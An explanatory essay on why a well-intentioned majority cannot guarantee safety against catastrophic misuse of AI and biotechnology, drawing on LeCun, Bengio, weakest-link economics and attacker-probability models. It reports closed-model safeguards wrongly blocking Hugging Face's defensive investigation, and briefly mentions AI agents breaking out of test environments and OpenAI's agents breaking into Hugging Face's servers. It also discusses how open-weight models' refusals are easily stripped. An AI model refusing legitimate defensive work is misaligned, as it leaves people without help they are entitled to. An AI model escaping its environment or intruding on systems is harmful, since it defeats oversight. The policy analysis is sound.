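# Why a well-intentioned majority does not guarantee safety against rare catastrophic misuse

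## The claim that good actors will outnumber bad ones

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm so large that society could not absorb or reverse it. The standard example is the release of an engineered pathogen, but an attack on the computers behind power, water and banking would also qualify if it did enough damage. People have worried about such acts since the first nuclear weapons, and the worry has spread to biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) as the tools have become cheaper and easier to use. A common reply is that most people mean no harm, and that these well-meaning people will keep the few dangerous ones in check because they also have most of the money, skill and equipment. The reply is plausible for many everyday dangers, but two computer scientists whose work underlies modern AI have argued in public since 2023 about whether it holds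 when one failure could be catastrophic.

A defence against misuse is any barrier between an attempt and the harm, such as a chatbot filter, a rule that makes laboratory suppliers screen their orders, a guard, a software patch or a vaccine. It can fail by letting a harmful attempt through, which is a miss (or false negative), or by blocking or flagging a harmless act, which is a false alarm (or false positive). Tightening a defence usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so its designer has to decide how many of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

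### LeCun's case

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against the motion at a June 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. In an interview before the debate, The Hub, a Canadian outlet, asked him whether AI might empower people who want to do horrible things. LeCun called this a legitimate concern, as old as technology itself, and said that people have always had countermeasures against bad actors. If bad actors get powerful AI, he said, good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and will have more powerful AI. As evidence, he cited social media platforms' heavy reliance on AI to take down terrorist propaganda, violent content and hate speech.

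LeCun took the claim further in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He said society could keep AI secret and hope the bad guys never get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He favoured opening it up. He described a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI", in which smarter and better systems would take down a malicious one, as police and armies do with criminals and invaders.

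In its strongest form, the claim is that good actors have the people and money to fund more research, that this research yields better tools, and that most of those tools go to people who want to stop attacks. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is a respectable precedent. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that people have for decades thought such software more secure because more developers can inspect it and fix its faults. *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, extends this reasoning to AI. It argues that open models give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can reach, while closed models would leave those capabilities with a few rich organisations.

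The evidence from social media supports this claim less than it seems to. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he vigorously defended the effectiveness of AI against hate speech on Facebook, a subject that had drawn intense criticism. Even if he was right, a moderation system can be successful while regularly missing some posts, because its success is an average over millions of them. It can also remove a missed post hours later, and its engineers can learn from the mistake.

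The comparison with police also has a gap, as the interviewer from TIME pointed out. Police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true at the time, but the example is an odd defence of the original claim, since the United States has a large, mostly peaceful and heavily armed majority and still suffers mass shootings.

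### Bengio's replies

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a longtime friend of LeCun and fellow Turing Award winner, spoke for the motion in Toronto. He told The Hub that once very powerful AI is easily accessible, it is "almost certain" that people with malicious intentions or a misguided understanding will instruct it in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. He made the argument at length that month in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he grants that most humans may be compassionate and hold high ethical standards, but writes that a few people with violent or misguided intentions and access to very dangerous technology are enough to cause a catastrophe.

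The reasoning is that a technology's danger grows with its power and with the number of people who can use it. Nuclear weapons are enormously powerful, but very few people can obtain the material or operate the weapons, whereas anyone can download software. Bengio also addresses the majority claim directly, imagining a critic who fears that limits on access would weaken the fight against a rogue AI, because safe systems would be in the majority. He agrees that good AI systems could help detect pathogens, track fraud and secure computers, but he would not trust them alone as a "silver bullet". He worries most that someone may find an improvement in method that suddenly makes one system far more powerful than the majority's systems, however many there are.

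Bengio returned to the question in July 2024. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* disputes the idea that if everyone had an advanced AI, the good AIs would beat the bad ones "because there are more good people". He doubts that an owner's goodwill is enough to make an AI behave well. Even if it were, the outcome would depend on the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how much defenders must spend to offset each dollar spent by attackers. Attackers can choose the line of attack that favours them most. He considers biological weapons the prime candidate, because an attacker can prepare in secret while defenders only begin looking for a cure after the release. He suggests that armies have rarely used such weapons largely because they cannot be sure that a pathogen will spare their own side. An AI bent on eliminating humanity would not have that worry. Bengio's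 main subject in the passage is rogue AI, but the point also applies to human attackers who do not care about surviving.

LeCun pictures a long contest that the side with more resources wins overall, while Bengio pictures one in which the attacker chooses the time and place and needs to win only once. Both kinds of contest exist, and most of their disagreement is about which kind AI will bring.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

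LeCun has since relied less on the claim that the good side will win and more on the claim that the danger is small. At a summit in Geneva in July 2025, he still argued that openness is safer because it fosters diversity, but said the biggest danger of AI "isn't bad behavior", according to Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025). He thinks the real threat is that a handful of companies will control everyone's supply of information. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, he dismissed doomsday security scenarios by recalling that people had fixed the spam and scams that came with email, French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. That month he told a United Nations audience that the dangers from bad people, including cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, are "very widely overstated", according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On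 the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). In November he wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had always hyped the dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) quotes the post alongside Amodei's own statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on such models.

These arguments need different evidence. The charge against Amodei concerns his motives, and even if it were true, we could not infer from it how many attacks a defence stops. The spam comparison is relevant, but a missed spam email does little harm, and the next version of the filter can do better.

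Bengio's recent statements are mostly about pace. In February 2026 he told Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In April, after Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, he challenged the precedent of open-source software. He told Nolan that AI can now scan public code for weaknesses much faster than people can, and that widely used open code may become a prime target. This is the most direct reply to the majority claim that either man has prompted, because open code's old advantage came from having many human readers, and a single attacker with a capable model no longer needs many. Defenders can run the same scan, so Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of firms to let them repair vital systems before attackers had similar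 tools.

Bengio and LeCun both disliked that arrangement. Bengio objected to private individuals deciding the fate of everyone's infrastructure and wanted a public agency to oversee such choices. Adnkronos' *Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun, speaking at VivaTech, thought it arrogant to believe that only a few people are fit to control AI. He accepts that developers should mitigate risks but denies that limiting access is a real security strategy.

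### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on a well-intentioned majority does not depend on AI, and it is easier to examine with the personalities removed:

1. In a large population there is a small residual of people who would cause mass harm if they could.
2. Technology brings the means of mass harm within reach of some of them.
3. Other people's good conduct does not cancel one successful attack.
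4. Over many attempts, an imperfect defence lets at least one through.
5. So a well-intentioned majority does not guarantee safety against catastrophic misuse.

Hardly anyone disputes that some bad actors exist, though people disagree about how many. LeCun grants that they exist. The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued on Bengio's side in Toronto, pointed in his interview with The Hub to mass shooters who want to kill as many people as possible. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio mentions people who might want to see humanity disappear.

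Whether AI gives bad actors the means to cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, and the evidence has changed. In January 2024 LeCun cited a RAND Corporation report to argue that existing AI systems made planning a biological attack no easier, since they only repeated what a web search would turn up. He added that "future systems are a different story". According to Transformer, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, concluded that advances in AI's scientific abilities had heightened the threat of new biological weapons, and described the growing use of AI in real cyberattacks. The earlier reassurance no longer holds for computer security, at least, but a heightened biological threat is not yet proof that a lone person could carry out an attack.

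The statement about good conduct is nearly a truism. If a million people refrain from releasing a pathogen, their restraint has no effect on one that somebody else releases. Decent people protect others by acting, whether by building defences, reporting suspects or treating the sick. LeCun never claimed otherwise. He claims that their efforts will be good enough, so his argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

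Suppose a defence stops 999 in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Now suppose defenders improve so quickly that each attempt has half the chance of the one before. If the first attempt has one chance in 1,000, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds stays below two in 1,000, however many are made. For "the bad guys always trail behind" to give lasting safety, it would have to mean this kind of improvement. A defence can therefore remain imperfect for ever and still probably never fail, provided that its failure rate falls fast enough or the attempts are few. The fourth step holds only where neither condition is met, so a critic of the argument should try to show that one of them is.

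In *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة*, an article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic in October 2026, Bengio writes that cyber defences will never be perfect, and that even a flawless technical barrier would leave people in the loop whom an attacker can persuade, bribe or blackmail. He was writing about AI agents that break out of their test environments, but a human attacker can exploit the same weakness.

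The *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* also contains a version of the argument in probabilities, which Bengio offered as a poll for experts. *P*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. *P*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that, if so, someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and *P*<sub>C</sub> the chance that someone makes it dangerously autonomous. *P*<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defences protect everyone anyway. All four assume no relevant change in regulation. The risk is then approximately

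*P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>).

For deliberate misuse alone, the formula for the risk simplifies to *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>), where *P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that defences hold. If, purely for illustration, *P*<sub>A</sub> is 0.5 and *P*<sub>B</sub> is 0.9, the risk is 0.45 per cent when *P*<sub>D</sub> is 0.99 and 9 per cent when it is 0.8. Any defensive benefit from a well-meaning majority is included in *P*<sub>D</sub>, so claiming that the majority guarantees safety means assuming that *P*<sub>D</sub> is exactly 1.

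Someone can accept all five steps without thinking a catastrophe likely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who argued on LeCun's side in Toronto, told The Hub that bad actors were the only plausible route to an existential threat. She doubted, however, that AI would give anyone a new way to destroy humanity, because an attack would have to get through so many layers of a resilient society. Her view amounts to a high estimate of *P*<sub>D</sub>, which is consistent with the conclusion. Someone who accepts the steps can also think that a well-intentioned majority helps. Bengio himself expects that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems would help to counter a rogue one if they were about as intelligent as it was.

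## Safety set by the least, the most or the sum of everyone's efforts

LeCun's appeal to the good side's advantages leaves out a step. Numbers and money protect a population only if some process turns many separate efforts into one level of safety, and economists distinguish three ways in which this can happen. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the efforts of two people, the protection they both enjoy may equal

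- *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, the sum of their efforts (total-effort safety),
- max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), the larger effort (best-shot safety), or
- min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), the smaller effort (weakest-link safety).

If two people contribute efforts of 2 and 5, protection is 7 under total effort, 5 under best shot and 2 under weakest link. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian illustrates these rules with a city under attack. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. If the city has several walls, only the highest one counts.

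Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the three rules in 1983 and used an island as his example of the weakest link. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on behavioural economics, retells the example with four landowners on a round island called Anarchia. Each builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If Carl builds a low one, the sea comes in over Carl's land and floods everybody, even though Andy built a high one.

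On Anarchia, everyone building high dykes and everyone building low ones are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no owner can do better by changing course alone. An owner who expects the others to build high will build high too, because a low dyke would leave the owner's own land open to flooding. This made Hirshleifer hopeful, and he thought it might explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. But an owner who expects even one neighbour to build low gains nothing by building high.

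### Varian's model

Varian turns these pictures into a small model. Each person *i* chooses an effort *x<sub>i</sub>*, which costs *c<sub>i</sub>* per unit, and receives a value *v<sub>i</sub>* if the system works. The probability that it works, *P*(*F*), rises with the protection level *F*, though each extra unit of protection adds less than the one before. The expected payoff is

*P*(*F*)*v<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*.

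A person acting alone would keep adding effort until the expected benefit of one more unit equaled its cost. Each person therefore has a preferred level of protection, which is higher for people who have more at stake or lower costs.

Under total effort, the person with the highest preferred level will top up whatever the others provide, and the others know this, so they contribute nothing. This is the only equilibrium unless people tie for the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Varian reaches the same result for best shot, where any effort below the highest is wasted. Under weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least active person, so any level of equal effort is an equilibrium, from zero up to the lowest preferred level in the group. Varian expects people to settle on the highest of these, since they all prefer it, but the person with the least to gain relative to the cost still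 sets the reliability for everyone.

Now suppose the group grows, and that people value the system equally but differ in their cost of effort. Under total effort, reliability depends on the lowest cost in the group, which a newcomer can lower but not raise, so newcomers never reduce reliability. Under weakest link, it depends on the highest cost, which a newcomer can raise but not lower, so newcomers never increase reliability.

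Suppose, for example, that *v* = 1 for everyone and *P*(*F*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>. A person with cost *c* then prefers a reliability of 1 − *c*. Three people with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 reach 90 per cent under total effort and at best 50 per cent under weakest link. If a fourth person joins with a cost of 0.8, total effort stays at 90 per cent and weakest link drops to at most 20 per cent. For larger groups, suppose that each person's cost is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expected reliability in the best equilibrium is then as follows.

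| People | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

All 99 people in the example want the system to work and value it equally, and their average cost is the same as in the smaller groups.

These effects come entirely from differences in cost. If everyone has a cost of 0.1, reliability is 90 per cent under both rules, whether the group has two members or two million. Under total effort the extra people free-ride, even though the best level of reliability for the group rises as more people benefit from it. So even where efforts add up, a larger majority is safer only if it brings in someone with a stronger motive or lower costs, or if its members find a way to make each other contribute.

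Money can help a weakest-link group, provided that it reaches the right place. Varian shows that the best level for such a group depends on its average cost and not on its highest. In the table, a group that shared its costs would aim for about 50 per cent whatever its size, so 99 people who paid for one another's dykes would do far better than the 1 per cent they reach separately. (Liability rules can also push people towards the best level, as Varian goes on to show.)

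All this assumes that everyone wants the system to work. A participant who wants it to fail will make no effort, which reduces safety to zero when it depends on the least effort. Under total effort, the group loses only that person's contribution, and under best shot it usually loses nothing. Varian also sketches a contest between one defender and one attacker, in which each side's cost relative to its stake decides the result. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. Even a poor attacker can have the lower ratio if they value destruction highly enough.

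In a model by Chowdhury et al. (2016) in which a group of attackers faces a group of defenders, only one attacker is active in any equilibrium, while all the defenders have to be active and exert the same effort.

### People who want to cooperate and still fail

Laboratory experiments had already counted against Varian's guess that a weakest-link group will find its best equilibrium. The classic ones are reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), and *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another, and then learned the lowest choice in the group. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's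 minimum, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Anyone who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96 per cent were choosing 7, the highest effort. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, even though they had just seen that they could all succeed together. In contrast, when students played in pairs and kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Pairs that changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

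The payoffs help explain why group size mattered so much. Suppose that the other players choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. A student in a pair needs to be just over 50 per cent sure that one partner will choose 7, while a student in a group of 15 needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of the 14 others, if they decide independently. In a group that size, small doubts about each of the others are enough for the effort to collapse, even if nobody is selfish or hostile.

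Later experiments are more encouraging. Devetag and Ortmann's review, *When and Why?* (2006), found that other laboratories had repeatedly reproduced the collapse, with groups as small as six, but also found many ways to prevent it. Groups did better when success paid more, when they started small and grew slowly, or when members could make free, non-binding announcements of what they intended to do. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The order of play also matters. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987), people who chose one after another came close to the theory's predictions under all three rules, while people who chose simultaneously made only partial progress towards them.

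These remedies suit a small group whose members share a goal and can watch one another, such as a few laboratories that handle the same dangerous material. They help much less when a participant is unknown to the others, and they offer nothing against someone who wants the group's protection to fail, because every subject in these experiments earned more when the group did well.

### Which rule fits which task

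Keeping a dangerous material away from everyone who would misuse it is close to a pure weakest-link problem. If 99 suppliers check their customers and one does not, a determined buyer only needs to find that one. The other 99 make the search longer, which helps, but they do not prevent the purchase. This is one reason the research institute RAND calls for international agreement. In its strategy against biological attacks that use AI, RAND (2026) proposes nine measures, including wider screening of customers and orders, and finds that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

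Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot task because only one laboratory has to succeed. A large, rich community has an advantage, since it can fund many attempts, and the failed ones cost money but do not undo a success. Once the vaccine exists, the supply of doses depends on everyone's total effort. Wiping out the disease is closer to a weakest-link task, because infection can persist wherever vaccination is lowest.

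The rule for patching shared software also changes between writing the fix and installing it. One competent programmer can write a fix for everybody, but whether it protects everybody depends on who installs it and on what the attacker is after. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, gives examples from computer security for each rule. An intruder who breaks into a single computer can often use it to reach the rest of a company's network, so the least protected machine matters most. An attacker who wants to take over most of the machines one by one faces their average level of protection. Best shot applies to information that a censor wants to remove from the internet, since one surviving copy keeps it available.

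LeCun's two advantages help with some kinds of task but not others. Being "more numerous" helps where contributions add up and people actually make them. His own example, taking down hate speech, fits because every post a moderator removes reduces the total. Being "well-funded", like his expectation that good people will have the more powerful AI, helps in best-shot tasks, where safety depends on the single greatest effort. Numbers help there too, since a large population is more likely to produce one brilliant defender. But neither advantage ensures that the weakest point is well protected. Wealthy people could pay to strengthen it, but they would have to find it first and its owner would have to let them.

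### AI developers and the least protected model

Suppose several developers offer AI models of about the same capability, each with its own safeguards against dangerous requests. A malicious user can pick any of them, so the least protected model determines what that user can obtain, however many of the other developers are careful. This holds only if the models are comparable and the user can choose freely among them.

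The most important comparison at present is with open-weight models, whose weights (the numerical parameters adjusted in training) are published so that anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. Estimates differ on how far they lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research putting it at 6 to 12 months. For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months. A user who cannot get help from today's best closed model can therefore usually get it from an open one within a year, though defenders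 may have made that help useless by then.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in safeguards than in capability. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said that many capable actors could obtain such a model and strip it of its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a comparison by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the risky tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test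 on it. A malicious user who knows of both models can use GLM-5.2 instead of trying to get past Claude's refusals.

Most developers of open models also do not check for this kind of risk very thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

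The AI case is worse than Anarchia in two ways. An owner in Anarchia can raise a low dyke later, but nobody can recall a published model, because copies are already on other people's computers. Published models are also harder to fix. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company hosting its own model can fix it for all users at once, but a fix for an open-weight model works only where the people who build on it adopt it. Safety is therefore set by the least safe of all the capable models anyone has ever released.

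The incentives also differ. On the island, a careless owner is flooded along with everyone else, so self-interest at least pushes each owner to match the neighbours. A developer whose model helps a stranger cause a catastrophe suffers no more than anyone else, apart from lawsuits and a ruined reputation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* acknowledges that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models.

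A common way of judging new releases may weaken the incentives further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is sensible for a single release. But by this measure, a developer who matches the least protected model adds little risk, and one who does better removes little. If every developer reasons this way, the industry can settle at the lowest level, much as the students did.

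However, malicious users do not always look for the least protected model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. These users had evidently not chosen the least protected model, perhaps because they wanted the most capable one, did not know how to get a less protected one, or did not think anyone was watching. Safeguards on closed models catch people like this even if open models have none, so the pure weakest-link rule overstates how exposed everyone is.

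Closing the weak link would also have drawbacks. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because, as Hugging Face argues, defenders need to match attackers. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open-weight models. This is a good argument for openness in computer security, but openness does not strengthen the safeguards of the least protected model. The argument also applies poorly to biology, where, as Bengio noted, the search for a cure starts late.

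RAND also qualifies its findings. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path, since an attacker would still have to overcome technical, operational and motivational barriers to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. In August 2026 she told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed. The least protected model thus determines what a malicious user can learn, but the later barriers still affect whether the user can act on it.

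### Few real systems are pure weakest links

An economist could object that this way of thinking rests on an imaginary island. Michael Brooks of the University of Tasmania disputes it even for that island. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, he points out that a worried owner can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. The owner will then stay dry even if the neighbour builds nothing.

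Brooks works this out for a square island with two owners, each holding half. The first owner needs three sides' worth of dyke to enclose one half completely. The second can use the dyke across the middle and needs only two more, so they build five sides in all. If they cooperated, four would be enough. Owners can therefore protect themselves, and each chooses the height, but in this example it takes a quarter more dyke.

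Computer security has a similar exception. Grossklags and colleagues describe a "weakest-target" game, in which an attacker compromises only the least protected players and leaves the others unharmed. A spammer looking for easily compromised machines behaves this way. The careful majority is safe in such a game, and in equilibrium people tend to spend more on protection than would be best for the group, because each tries to stay just above the lowest level.

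Other rules are mixtures of the pure ones. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper, ranks the efforts from smallest to largest and takes their weighted sum. The result is total effort if every weight is 1, and weakest link if the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call the goods that lie in between "weaker-link" and "better-shot", and their examples include dykes, disease control and protection against computer viruses.

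Under the mixtures, raising the lowest effort still adds the most protection per unit of effort. Suppose three contributors make efforts of 1, 4 and 4, weighted 1, 0.5 and 0.25 from lowest to highest, which gives protection of 4. If one of the stronger contributors doubles their effort from 4 to 8, protection rises to 5. If the weakest contributor instead goes from 1 to 4, protection rises to 7, with one unit less of extra effort. The majority's efforts do add to protection here, but each unit of effort adds four times as much at the lowest level as at the highest.

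So the objection is right about the classification, and anyone who calls a system a weakest link should show that its least protected part exposes the others and that the others cannot easily protect themselves. Hijacked computers that send spam usually don't meet both conditions. An engineered pathogen that spreads between people comes much closer. People can still use protective equipment, isolation or a vaccine, and several independent barriers can stand between an attacker and a release, in which case safety depends on the strongest barrier. But a household that isolates itself from an infection also has to cut itself off from other people, including those who grow its food and run its hospitals.

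## How few dangerous actors are enough

Preventing an engineered pandemic is close to a weakest-link problem, because a single release could be enough to cause one. The danger depends on how many people would release a pathogen and how likely each of them is to succeed, and neither number has to be large for the danger to be serious.

### Bostrom's residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it themselves. They might do so out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, because an extortion plot went too far, or to see what would happen.

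Nick Bostrom proposed a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Suppose the American government believes Szilard's warning and bans nuclear physics. Students guess at the reason for the ban, and some guess right. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the secret, and scientists abroad discover it anyway. The government then tries to confiscate all the glass, but broken panes lie everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are lost and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

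The hypothesis he draws from this is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
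- *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security at stake.
- *Diverse motivations.* A large population has a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the residual.

By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. (His remedies, far stronger policing and global governance, are a separate matter.)

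With his figure of 99 per cent, Bostrom already assumes that nearly everyone abhors the act, so pointing out that most people are decent does not contradict him.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. He uses the term Type-1 vulnerability for a technology so destructive and so easy to use that this residual makes devastation extremely likely under the default condition. "Easy nukes" is one example. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could in a year produce a biological agent whose single release killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

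### The chance of at least one success

Let *M* be the number of malicious people who have access to a dangerous technology, and *r* the chance that any one of them succeeds in a given year. One of them fails with probability 1 − *r*. If their chances are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*M*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*M*</sup>.

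Over *t* years the exponent becomes *Mt*, provided that *M* and *r* stay the same and those who fail can try again.

Suppose a technology has 100 million users and one in ten million is malicious, a tenth of Bostrom's proportion. The number of malicious users, *M*, is then 10. If each has a 1 per cent chance of success per year (*r*), the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 per cent, in one year and 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, over ten years. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

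| Case | *M* | *r* | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million more users, all harmless | 10 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million more users, same mix as before | 20 | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| Half as many malicious users | 5 | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| Defences ten times as good | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| One user in a million malicious | 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

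The number of harmless users does not appear in the formula. In the starting case they outnumber the malicious ones by ten million to one, and doubling their number would not by itself change the risk. They can lower it only by reducing *r*, through building defences or catching plots, or by reducing *M*, through keeping someone from becoming malicious or from getting access. So LeCun's claim must be that a larger good side lowers *r* faster than *M* grows.

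*M* will tend to grow, because wider access brings in people of every kind. If the number of users doubles each year and the mix of users stays the same, *r* has to halve each year to keep the annual risk constant. *M* also rises when a technology becomes easier to use, because people who already had access become able to use it. According to Axios, RAND researchers are studying how AI agents might lower the expertise needed for biological weapons.

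Bostrom thinks halving the number of malicious people might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, which would make it less worthwhile than the table suggests. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. If it lets an average person kill a million people or more, the number may be about as likely to be a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of about four powers of ten. Halving the number of malicious people protects civilisation only if the number of attackers required lies between the old total and the new one. That interval is about 0.3 of a power of ten wide, or roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the range.

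The two results are consistent because they apply to different situations. When *M* times *r* is small, halving *M* nearly halves the risk. But if a technology is so easy to use that thousands of people could each succeed, halving their number still leaves more than enough people to cause a catastrophe.

### The models of Sotos and Bengio

The physician John Sotos used the same mathematics in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) to estimate how long such civilisations last, which is one of the unknowns in the Drake equation for the number of civilisations we might hear from. His model has two parameters, the number of people able to end a civilisation and the yearly probability that each of them does so. The expected lifetime in years is less than 1 divided by the product of the two. With ten people and a probability of 1 per cent, it is less than ten years.

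Sotos used counts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to estimate how many people have the relevant knowledge. Even with optimistic assumptions about their psychology, he found that a civilisation's median survival time was decades to centuries. Half of all civilisations would disappear in each such period, leaving only about one in 10<sup>24</sup> after 80 periods. He offers this as a reason why we have not heard from other civilisations. The count is the weak point, because writing a paper in a field takes far less ability than using that field to end civilisation. The model also leaves out improvements in defences.

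Bengio's 2023 poll uses four conditional probabilities and does not include *M*. His *P*<sub>B</sub> is already the chance that at least one person deliberately gives a superhuman AI a catastrophic goal. His *P*<sub>D</sub>, the chance that existing defences protect everyone, is a single number for the whole world over ten years. Sotos in effect treats each attacker's chance of success as independent, while Bengio treats the adequacy of the defences as one fact that is true or false for all attackers.

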